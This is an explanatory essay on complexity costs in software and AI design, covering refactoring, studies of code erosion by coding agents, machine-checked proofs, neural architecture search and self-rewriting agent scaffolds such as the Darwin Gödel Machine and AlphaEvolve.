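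However, the gradient adjusts all of a network's neurons together, so developers do not have to redesign them one group at a time. Coupling between neurons therefore matters mainly to people who want to edit a finished model. For progress from one model to the next, the relevant d is the number of other choices in the training recipe that a developer has to reconsider after changing one. A low d would mean that most improvements to the data, the network design or the training schedule still work when developers combine them. OpenAI's trouble with Divine Rapier was an exception, but one case is not enough to tell how common such interactions are.

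## Refactoring and modular redesign

In McNerney and colleagues' model, lower coupling permanently speeds up improvement, whereas better screening of candidates brings only a one-time gain. Programmers lower coupling by refactoring, which means restructuring a program without changing what it does.

### Why selection rarely rewards ease of change

Natural selection favours organisms that do well now, even if others would be easier to improve later. Suppose a mutation loosens the coupling between two traits but lowers fitness by 1%, and the looser coupling starts to help after 1,000 generations. If half the population carries the mutation at first, only about 1 individual in 23,000 still carries it by then. A mutation with no immediate effect on fitness is not selected against, but it can spread only by chance.

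There are exceptions. In bacteria, a gene variant that raises the mutation rate can spread along with a helpful mutation it produced, but only if that mutation appears before the variant dies out.

A designer can spend time now to make later changes easier. If a refactoring takes 40 hours and cuts the average later change from 5 hours to 3, it saves as much time as it took after 20 changes. During the refactoring, the designer can work on a separate copy of the program that is useless or worse than the original, because nobody has to rely on it yet.

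Refactoring still takes some foresight, since loosening a link that nobody will need to change is wasted work. But the designer doesn't have to predict the exact changes. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin) describes the common view that modularity creates "option value" because it makes a design easier to adapt, even when nobody knows yet how it will need to change.

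### A function with five callers

A small example shows how refactoring works. An online shop has a function that looks up an order's date and returns it as American-style text, such as "12/05/2026" for 5 December 2026. Five other parts of the program call it. The order page, the receipt and the delivery email show the text to customers. The tax report and the refund checker turn it back into a date and calculate with that.

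The shop now wants to show European customers "05/12/2026". If a programmer simply changes the function, the tax report will count a December sale as a sale in May. Nothing crashes, so the mistake could go unnoticed for months. A safer way is to refactor first:

1. The programmer writes tests that record what the program does now. For the order of 5 December, the function returns "12/05/2026", the tax report puts the sale in the fourth quarter, and the refund checker accepts a return on 4 January but not on 5 January.
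2. The programmer writes two new functions, one that looks up the date and one that turns a date into text. The old function stays but now just calls the two new ones, so none of the five callers has to change. The tests should still pass.
3. The programmer switches the tax report and the refund checker to the function that returns the date itself, running the tests after each switch.
4. The programmer switches the other three callers to the new functions and deletes the old one.

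The shop's customers notice no difference. The second step makes the program slightly longer and slower, so a search that kept only improvements would have rejected it. But the programmer can now change the date's style or translate it without affecting the tax report or the refund checker.

The three parts that show the date still depend on its style, as they should. In 1986, the computer scientist Fred Brooks distinguished accidental complexity, which engineers create and can remove, from essential complexity, which comes from the problem itself. Refactoring can remove only the accidental kind. If AI systems become more coupled because their tasks are more coupled, refactoring will not help much.

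### The redesign of Mozilla

Refactoring can also change the structure of a very large program. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, studied the web browser Mozilla, which began as a company's product and became open source. Its developers then redesigned it to be more modular.

The researchers built a design structure matrix whose rows and columns were source files. They measured how far a change could spread with the propagation cost, the share of all pairs of files in which a change to one could affect the other, directly or through a chain of dependencies, counting each file as affecting itself.

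For example, suppose five files form a loop, each depending on the next. A change to any file could reach all five, so the propagation cost is 100%. Removing one dependency leaves a chain, where a change to one file can reach another in only 15 of the 25 possible pairs (counting each file paired with itself), so the propagation cost falls to 60%. A few well-chosen changes can therefore greatly limit how far later ones spread.

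Before the redesign, Mozilla was less modular than Linux, an operating system that volunteers in many places wrote together. Afterwards it was significantly more modular than before, and more modular than Linux. MacCormack and colleagues conclude that managers can greatly change a product's structure on purpose, even if it starts out tightly coupled.

They call their results exploratory, and the propagation cost measures how far a change could spread rather than how far changes actually spread. In the sensor system that Giffin and colleagues studied, most changes caused no others. More direct evidence comes from Microsoft, where a dedicated refactoring effort on Windows 7 significantly reduced both dependencies between modules and post-release defects, according to a study cited in *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025).

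### How software ages

From 1974 onwards, the computer scientists Manny Lehman and László Belady formulated laws about how software changes over time. One, the law of continuing change, holds that a program used in the real world becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Another, the law of increasing complexity, holds that a program becomes more complex as it changes unless people work to maintain or reduce its complexity. Lehman made an exception for programs written to an exact and fixed specification.

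Together, the two laws predict a cost of complexity for any useful program whose developers neglect refactoring. But they are generalisations from experience, and they don't specify how much work it takes to keep complexity down.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured how 473 Python projects had aged. They used two scores between 0 and 1. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. They first give each function a mass:

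mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of points where a function can branch, plus one. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its line count, and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines and complexity 20, and five functions of 25 lines and complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into four equal pieces would reduce erosion to zero even if the pieces still depended on each other, so erosion is only a rough sign of coupling.

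Erosion grows slowly in human projects. It rose over time in 53% of them, and the median increase between sampled versions was 0.005. The most popular projects had an average erosion of 0.37, compared with 0.33 for hobby projects. Developers thus seem able to prevent much of the growth in complexity that Lehman described, although projects that became unmanageable were less likely to become popular.

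### Programs that agents extend again and again

An AI agent could refactor more often than people do, because its work is cheap and it doesn't get bored. So far, agents that weren't told to refactor have mostly let their programs deteriorate faster. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, on 36 programming problems. Each problem has three to eight stages, and the agent must extend its own program from one stage to the next. The instructions specify what the program should do but not how to organise it, and the agent cannot see the tests.

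One problem is to write a tool that searches source code. At first it only has to search Python files for words and simple patterns. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it.

| | Human projects | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
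| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |

The average number of complicated functions rose from 3.6 at the first stage to 23.7 at the last. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The agent had written nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of one small function that could handle them all.

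No model solved any problem completely. GPT-5.5 did best, but it passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages. These tests include those from earlier stages, so a single early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. On tests of the new features alone, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages.

The cost of each stage also more than doubled between the first and the last. This may reflect a cost of complexity, but the agents had more code to read by then, and later features may have been harder to add to any program. The comparison with human projects is loose because an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a human step is the gap between two versions picked at random.

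Orlanski and colleagues then instructed three models to avoid common kinds of bad code. This cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The programs generally started cleaner but got worse at about the same rate as before. Only GPT-5.4's programs improved from start to finish.

### Whether untidy code slows the next change

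Untidy code matters here only if it makes later changes harder. Two recent experiments tested whether it does by giving an agent the same task on code written by human developers and on code written by agents.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of real Python projects. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers'. But about two-thirds of the time, the agent's own code already failed tests for earlier tasks. When it passed all of them, agents solved 2.7 points more tasks than they did on the developers' code, though the 95% confidence interval (−0.5 to +6.1) includes zero.

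Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found much the same over longer sequences and with newer models. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests each. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but nobody told the agent the result. In separate comparisons, they measured how often an agent completed the next request on different kinds of code. These are the percentages for three models:

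| Model | Developers' code | Its own code, checked | One earlier request failed | Three or more failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 61.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1 | 92.8 | 88.2 | 81.0 |

When an agent's own code worked, it was nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code. Unnoticed mistakes did far more damage than building on the agent's working code. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but finished only 51% of the chains of requests with every test passing. Compounding explains much of this gap, because an agent that fails 5% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 requests without a failure.

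The agents could not reliably find their own mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Telling the agents only that a request had failed and giving them one chance to repair it raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on maintaining programs as they changed and found that these models also struggled to avoid breaking existing features.

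These results seem to conflict with the ageing that Orlanski and colleagues measured, but the agents in that study designed each program from scratch. In the other two experiments, the agents made a limited number of changes to a structure inherited from human developers. Twenty requests may also be too few for a bad structure to matter much. So far, there is good evidence that agents' unnoticed mistakes slow later work, but much weaker evidence that their untidy code does.

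### How well agents refactor

Coding agents do refactor in practice. Horikawa and colleagues examined 14,998 sets of changes that agents made to open-source Java programs and found that 26.1% were explicitly meant as refactoring. The most common individual operations were renaming a variable and changing a variable's type, which make code easier to read but barely affect coupling. About half of the operations were higher-level, which can change how parts of a program fit together.

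The refactoring slightly reduced the code's size and complexity, but it did not consistently reduce the number of code smells, which are signs of poor design such as a class that does too many things. People don't always do better. An earlier study that Horikawa and colleagues cite found that fewer than 10% of refactorings removed code smells, while more than 30% introduced new ones. Another found that only large, systematic refactorings measurably improved quality.

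The data come from agents available in 2025, and newer ones may well refactor better. Neither study of refactoring measured whether it made later changes less work, which is the outcome that matters most for the cost of complexity.

### Machine-checked proofs

Refactoring is only as safe as the tests that check it, and most programs have far more possible inputs than anyone could test. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, but a mathematical proof can cover every input.

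Formal verification means proving that a program has a certain property, with a computer checking each step. It used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source code libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years and patched some of them before completing the proofs.

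The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 such programs finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, not just the inputs someone had tried. The proofs apply within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

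Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proofs, because a proof checker can verify them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so the model has to try again. Proof checking could replace code review by models, which Cuadron and Gupta found unreliable, at least for properties that someone has stated precisely.

Proofs make later changes safer. If a programmer changes a library and breaks its proof, the checker reports this before the change reaches anyone else. A proof can also stop a change from spreading, so that the library works like an absorber in an engineered product. If other parts of a program rely only on a proved property of the library, a programmer can rewrite the inside of the library as long as that property still holds.

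But a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. In the online shop, a proof that the program never crashes would not have prevented the tax report from moving December sales to May. Refactoring needs the stronger guarantee that the old and new versions give the same result for every input. Proving this does not require a separate description of the correct behaviour, because the old version serves as the standard.

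The proofs are also large. The total in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, works out at about 1.5 million lines per library. The proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so even a small change to a library can require new ones. Proofs could therefore add work to every change, and their value for refactoring depends on how easily an AI can update them.

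In AI research, proofs would help with the software that prepares data and runs training. For example, a proof can show that a rewritten data loader delivers exactly the same examples as the old one. But no one knows how to state and prove that a new training recipe will produce a better model.

### Whether trained weights can be refactored

Refactoring a trained network would mean reorganising its weights so that its behaviour stays the same but each ability becomes easier to change separately. Developers can already make some changes that preserve behaviour exactly, such as swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, or doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. But the neurons still serve the same features after these changes, so the abilities remain coupled.

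Pruning goes further by removing weights or whole neurons that seem to matter little. Developers usually then train the network further to repair the damage. Pruning works well when a network has parts to spare, but badly when features share neurons, as in the example of three features in two neurons. If a developer deletes the second neuron, features 2 and 3 both have a weight of −1/2 on the remaining one, and the network can no longer tell them apart. Pruning also removes the parts that contribute least to the network's performance, which are not necessarily the parts that couple its abilities together. Weight-sparse models avoid some of this problem because they have few connections throughout training, but they need much more compute.

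In distillation, developers train a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. A student language model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These contain more information than the correct token alone because they include the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives. The student can have a different design and start from random weights, so it need not inherit the teacher's internal structure. Distillation is the existing method closest to rewriting a program while keeping what it does.

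A new structure isn't necessarily better, though. The Picbreeder comparison by Kumar and colleagues was in effect a small case of distillation, and the network trained to copy the skull was more entangled than the evolved original. Distillation rewards the student only for matching the teacher's outputs, so developers who want a modular student have to reward modularity too. The extra loss that Sheppard and colleagues used to encourage regular patterns is one way to attempt this, but they demonstrated it on small networks.

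It is also hard to check that the behaviour has stayed the same. A programmer who splits a function can often list everything that calls it, and can sometimes prove that the two versions agree. A language model has no such list, and a student that matches its teacher on a million test prompts may still differ on a subject that none of them covers. Emergent misalignment shows that such differences can appear far from the training data. Developers can therefore refactor the code around a model much more reliably than the model itself, and to change the weights' design they mostly retrain from scratch.

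## Automated architecture search and large design jumps

Retraining from scratch lets developers give a new model any design, but they still have to find a better design. If small improving steps cannot reach it, they need a non-local jump. Since 2016, researchers have used a lot of computing power to automate the search for better networks.

### Why small steps miss distant designs

A network might have 20 on-or-off design choices, such as whether a layer has a shortcut to a later one. A search changes one choice at a time and keeps the change if the network improves. It stops at a local optimum, a design that none of the 20 possible changes improves. A much better design might differ from this one in five choices, but the search will never reach it if every design in between is worse.

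Changing five choices at once could reach the better design. However, there are 15,504 ways to pick five choices out of 20, and a blind search needs about that many attempts on average to find the right set. With 100 choices there are about 75 million ways, nearly 5,000 times as many, while the number of single changes only rises from 20 to 100. The cost of complexity therefore rises much faster for blind jumps than for small steps. Jumps avoid that cost only if the designer has some idea of where a better design is likely to be.

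A designer can also go through worse designs to reach a better one, as in refactoring, but this too requires some idea of which direction leads to one.

### How architecture search works

A network's architecture is its design, including the types and sizes of its layers and the connections between them. Neural architecture search automates the choice of architecture. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide such a search into three parts:

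- The search space is the set of designs that the search may consider. People usually fix the overall structure of the network and leave open only a small block, called a cell, which the network repeats many times.
- The search method chooses which designs to try. It may pick them at random, alter designs that did well, or learn which choices tend to work.
- The evaluation method estimates how good each design is. Training every candidate fully is the most reliable way but takes the most compute. Cheaper methods stop weak candidates early or let all candidates share one set of weights.

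Most architecture searches work by trial, but some use gradients. DARTS, for example, lets each connection use a weighted mixture of all the allowed operations. The weights are continuous, so backpropagation can compute gradients for them. This extends gradient training to some choices between designs, but only among the operations that people put into the mixture.

### The first large searches

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network, the controller, to design others. The controller outputs a list of choices, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer. Its reward is the resulting network's accuracy, after training, on held-back images. The controller becomes more likely to repeat choices that lead to better results than the recent average.

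Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics chips (GPUs) and tried 12,800 designs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that this took three to four weeks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best network got 3.65% of the test images wrong. Two versions of DenseNet, a human design, had reached 3.74% and 3.46%. The search itself produced a design with an error of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% only after Zoph and Le added 40 filters to each layer.

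Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with a simple form of evolution:

1. The algorithm trains 100 networks with random designs.
2. It draws 25 of them at random and copies the design of the most accurate one.
3. It makes a small random change to the copy, such as rerouting one connection or replacing one operation.
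4. It trains the new network from scratch, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member.

The last three steps then repeat. Removing the oldest network instead of the worst prevents a design from surviving long on one lucky score, because the design must score well each time the algorithm retrains it.

One search ran on 450 GPUs for about seven days and produced 20,000 networks. The best design, AmoebaNet-A, correctly classified 82.8% of the test photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The best human-designed network of similar size in the comparison reached 81.5%. A much larger version of AmoebaNet-A reached 83.9%, a record at the time.

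AmoebaNet-A came from many small changes inside an outer structure that people had fixed beforehand, not from a large jump. The algorithm could at most cross a shallow valley, since a slightly worse design could still become a parent if the random draw contained nothing better.

### How close random designs came

A search method is useful only if it beats picking designs at random from the same search space. Li and Talwalkar tested this on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection for language models. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

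| Source of the design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | 62.4 |
| ENAS, a faster successor | 56.3 |
| DARTS | 55.7 |
| Random search, stopping weak candidates early | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| LSTM, a human design from 1997, with tuned settings | 56.3 |
| LSTM with a more flexible output layer | 54.4 |

Li and Talwalkar found that random search did about as well as specialised architecture search methods. When they repeated the best random search, it scored 56.5 instead of 55.5, so differences of a point mean little. They also could not reproduce the published score for ENAS. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS.

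The LSTM's score is more surprising because Zoph and Le's 2016 design had beaten every LSTM in their comparison by at least six points. With better training, the old LSTM beat that design by about six points, using less than half as many parameters.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, found a similar pattern on images. They compared the designs from each of eight search methods with random designs from the same space, using the same training recipe for both. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched designs did worse on average. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points, while switching from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate gained more than 3.

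Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the search space that DARTS uses, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they replaced the allowed operations with deliberately poor ones, the scores shifted by only 0.18 points. The number of cells, which people set by hand, mattered much more. A jump can gain little in a space like this because people have already excluded nearly all the bad designs and made the most important choices themselves.

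Some comparisons favour the specialised methods. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), reinforcement learning beat random search on CIFAR-10 by more than one percentage point. Real and colleagues' evolutionary search also beat random search, but Li and Talwalkar object that they trained every random candidate fully, when early stopping would have let random search try many more candidates.

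### Good designs that lie close together

For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained all of the roughly 423,000 designs in a search space. The best one classified 94.32% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A cell modelled on ResNet, a well-known human design, reached 93.12%, so the best design made about 17% fewer errors.

Designs that differed by a few edits, each of which adds or removes a connection or replaces an operation, tended to score alike. The similarity disappeared at about six edits. A random guess had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting one of the top designs, but 35.4% of the designs in the search space were within six edits of one. A search that takes small steps therefore often starts close enough to a top design to find it.

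White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, tested the simplest such search, called hill climbing. It starts from a random design, trains all the neighbouring designs, moves to the best one, and stops when no neighbour is better. They ran it from every starting point in a space of 15,625 designs, each with 24 neighbours:

| Scores used | Local optima | Starting points that led to the best design |
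|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| A single training run | 55 | 6.71% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.717% |

If scores were random, 1 design in 25 would beat all 24 of its neighbours, giving 625 local optima. The real space had far fewer, so hill climbing seldom got stuck far from a good design. Many of the local optima where it did get stuck existed only because the scores were noisy. Averaging three training runs instead of using one removed more than half of the local optima and made success seven times as likely. More accurate measurements may therefore be enough for a search that seems to need a large design jump.

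White and colleagues also tried a space of about 10¹⁸ designs, using a statistical model to estimate the scores. With the noise reduced, hill climbing beat every other method they compared. But these spaces contain only variations on a cell for classifying small images, and Ying and colleagues deliberately chose theirs to include cells like successful human-designed ones. These results therefore don't show how deep the valleys are between fundamentally different kinds of network.

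### The transformer and its refinements

Language models went through a more fundamental change. When Zoph and Le began their search, the standard design for language was the recurrent network, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which replaces the running summary with attention, a mechanism that lets the network draw directly on other tokens in the text. Zoph and Le's search could not have found the transformer, because all of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ designs in its search space for language were recurrent.

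People used what they already knew to make this jump. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, so the new step was to remove the recurrence. They also had a reason to try it, since a network without recurrence can process all the tokens of a training text at once and so trains faster.

Later searches refined the transformer. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used an evolutionary search over about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ possible designs. The search started from copies of the transformer, which the team found necessary for strong results. It cost up to $150,000 and used 200 of Google's TPU chips, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). The resulting design matched the original large transformer at translation with 37.6% fewer parameters. A larger version set a record for translating English into German.

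*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave its search much more freedom. The search built designs from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, so it could in principle have produced something quite unlike a transformer. But 78% of random programs of the same length as the transformer's failed within five minutes of training because they became numerically unstable. The search therefore started from copies of the transformer again.

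The search tried about 25,000 candidates, and most of the gain came from two small changes. One squares the output of each ReLU, and the other adds a step to attention that mixes information from neighbouring tokens. The winning design also contained changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, and one that generally made it worse. So and colleagues identified these by testing the changes separately, which evolution cannot do.

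The gains persisted at larger sizes. With 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed a third of the compute to match a standard transformer. In a test with 537 million parameters, it needed about half as much as a transformer that already had the best known improvements. But when So and colleagues plotted loss against compute, the lines for Primer and the transformer were roughly parallel, so Primer saves a fixed fraction of the compute and leaves the scaling exponent unchanged. With an exponent of 0.12, a threefold saving lowers excess loss by 12% for the same compute budget. This gain happens only once, so steady progress would require repeated discoveries of this kind.

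Almost any random design works in a narrow search space, but none is very different from the rest. Open search spaces such as Primer's do contain very different designs, but most random programs in them do not work at all.

### Designs proposed by language models

A language model might do better, because it can use what people already know about networks to decide where to jump. It can also write a new design as program code, so nobody has to list the options in advance. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that works this way. The paper was first titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under that title.

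ASI-Arch looked for better forms of linear attention. In ordinary attention, the work grows with the square of the text's length, because the network compares every token with the others. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size instead, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. The starting point was DeltaNet, an existing design of this kind. The system works in a loop:

1. A language model reads summaries of earlier experiments and relevant ideas from about 100 human papers. It then modifies one of the ten best designs so far.
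2. Other checks reject proposals that repeat earlier ideas or contain obvious mistakes.
3. The system trains the new design as a small network with 20 million parameters and repairs the code if it crashes.
4. A language model analyses the result and stores the lessons for later rounds.

Of 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet at this size. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of them with 340 million parameters and report that 105 achieved state-of-the-art results. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters, and the best beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 percentage points across 14 tests. Mamba2, a strong human-designed model, beat it by 0.34 points.

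The improvement is probably real but small. All five designs predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet and Mamba2. Their average gain was 0.77 points on the kinds of test that had guided the search, but only 0.29 on new kinds. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, so gains of this size may partly reflect chance. The five designs also trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42–99% more memory. Every design trained on the same amount of text, but with equal time and hardware DeltaNet could have trained on more.

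Xu and colleagues also point out that the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. This is weak evidence that the system was learning, because the count would grow in proportion even without learning if every attempt had the same chance of beating a fixed baseline. The loss of the top 50 designs also kept falling, which is better evidence of learning.

The winning designs were close to existing ones. They added several parallel paths to DeltaNet, along with gates that control how much each path contributes. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from. In the 105 successful designs, 48.6% of the ideas came from the human papers, 44.8% came from earlier experiments and 6.6% were original. In the other designs, 10.4% were original, so the less original designs tended to do better.

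When the system applied rules from its best designs to three other networks with 340 million parameters, their average scores rose by 0.14 to 2.05 points. The two smallest gains were in Mamba2 and HGRN2, which human researchers had already optimised heavily. If improvements carry over this easily, they are only loosely coupled to the rest of the design. In McNerney and colleagues' model, that would allow faster long-run progress.

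*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) tried to widen the range of ideas by giving AI agents the profiles of researchers from different disciplines. These teams explored more kinds of mechanism and found better designs than teams without profiles. They started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer relative of DeltaNet, and searched using networks with 150 million parameters. The best design, which was then tested with 1.3 billion parameters, adds one more form of memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, so it too was a refinement. Teams that optimised only for predicting text found improvements that carried over less consistently to other tests.

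*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) applies a related approach to image networks. Its agents write down each idea as a hypothesis about why a mechanism should help, then use the evidence to decide which idea to pursue next. This resembles how people arrived at the transformer more than random mutation does.

### Searches that start from a trained model

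Training every candidate from scratch is expensive, so some developers search for changes to a model they have already trained. Gu and colleagues called this "post neural architecture search" in the title of their 2025 paper on the language model Jet-Nemotron, which *LLMForge* (2026) cites.

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a newer example, a released model that NVIDIA shrank from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion so that a heavily compressed version fits in 24 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA first reordered parts of the large model without changing what it does. A small add-on called a router then learned by gradient which parts to keep, while distillation trained the smaller model.

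This search is practical because it can use gradients and an existing model's knowledge, but both tie it to the original design. It chooses which parts of the large model to keep, so it cannot find a fundamentally different kind of network. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) likewise combined known kinds of layer in its search for fast small language models. The resulting design scored at least 1.21 percentage points higher on common-sense tests than every other model of about 500 million parameters in the comparison.

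### Why a large jump could go unnoticed

Automated searches have so far refined known designs, but their tests would also have missed many very different designs. Most searches train small networks for a short time, so they discard any design whose advantage appears only at a larger scale. Changing a network's size can alter the ranking of even similar designs. When Yang and colleagues changed the number of cells in 32 networks, some moved by as many as 18 places.

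A new design may also need new training settings. The transformer and the Evolved Transformer, for example, did best with different schedules for reducing the size of the training steps. Searches usually train all candidates with the same settings, which tend to suit familiar designs, so a good new architecture can look bad until someone changes the settings too.

ASI-Arch automatically rejects any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that such a large improvement means the network can see the tokens it is supposed to predict. That assumption is usually sensible, but the rule would also reject a real breakthrough. Xu and colleagues later test for such leaks directly by altering later tokens and checking whether the results for earlier ones change. Running this test on the rejected designs would separate breakthroughs from mistakes.

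The number of experiments is also small for an event as rare as the invention of the transformer. If one proposal in 100,000 were that good, a search with 1,773 proposals would have less than a 2% chance of including one, and a search as long as Primer's would have about a 22% chance. The original ASI-Arch search relied on o3 and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2025, and stronger models may choose better large design changes.

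The leading companies publish few details of their architectures, so outsiders don't know whether their best models use designs from automated search. Among the work covered here, the largest published test of a newly discovered design is Primer's, which used a model with 1.9 billion parameters. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt is much larger, but it is a reduced version of an existing model.

Large design jumps would become essential only if small improvements ran out. ASI-Arch was still finding designs with a lower loss late in its search, so small improvements had not yet run out, at least for linear attention.

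## Programs that rewrite themselves

ASI-Arch and similar systems use a language model to search for better networks. Other systems leave the network unchanged and search for better software around it. This software, called a scaffold, includes the model's tools, its instructions and the steps it follows on a task. An AI agent that can program can edit its own scaffold, and an agent that has become better at programming may also make better edits.

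In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will be beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Newer systems therefore try each change and measure the result.

### The common loop

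Most of these systems work in roughly the same way:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs.
2. A language model reads the parent's code, often with its scores or a record of its failures, and proposes a change.
3. An automatic test runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program joins the archive and may become a parent later.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the test as the fitness function. Unlike random mutations, though, the model's edits can respond to a specific failure. After reading how an agent ruined a file by rewriting all of it, a model can propose a tool that edits single lines. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) point out in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a random edit would almost always break the program.

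However, the model can only partly predict which changes will help. In one Darwin Gödel Machine run, just 51% of the new agents could still do basic code editing. The model's changes are far more likely to help than random ones, but the system still needs the test to find out which changes helped.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the loop to problems where a program can score the answers. The user marks the code that may change and supplies the scoring function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of proposals are enough for the system, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions from smaller models. On a matrix multiplication problem, the results got worse when the team used only a small model, left out background information or restarted every proposal from the original program. AlphaEvolve's performance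 therefore depends on both the knowledge behind the proposals and the archive of earlier programs.

The team also used it to improve Google's own computing:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| The way a program divides up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | Program 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
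| The code for attention in a transformer | Core 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips | Unnecessary bits removed |

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so by speeding up Gemini's training it helped to improve its own successor, but the effect is small. If making the multiplication program 23% faster saves 1% of the training time, that program must take up only about 5% of it, and even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%. Other design tools found the same circuit simplification later in the process, so AlphaEvolve's circuit change mattered less than it might seem. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of feedback into the next AlphaEvolve takes months.

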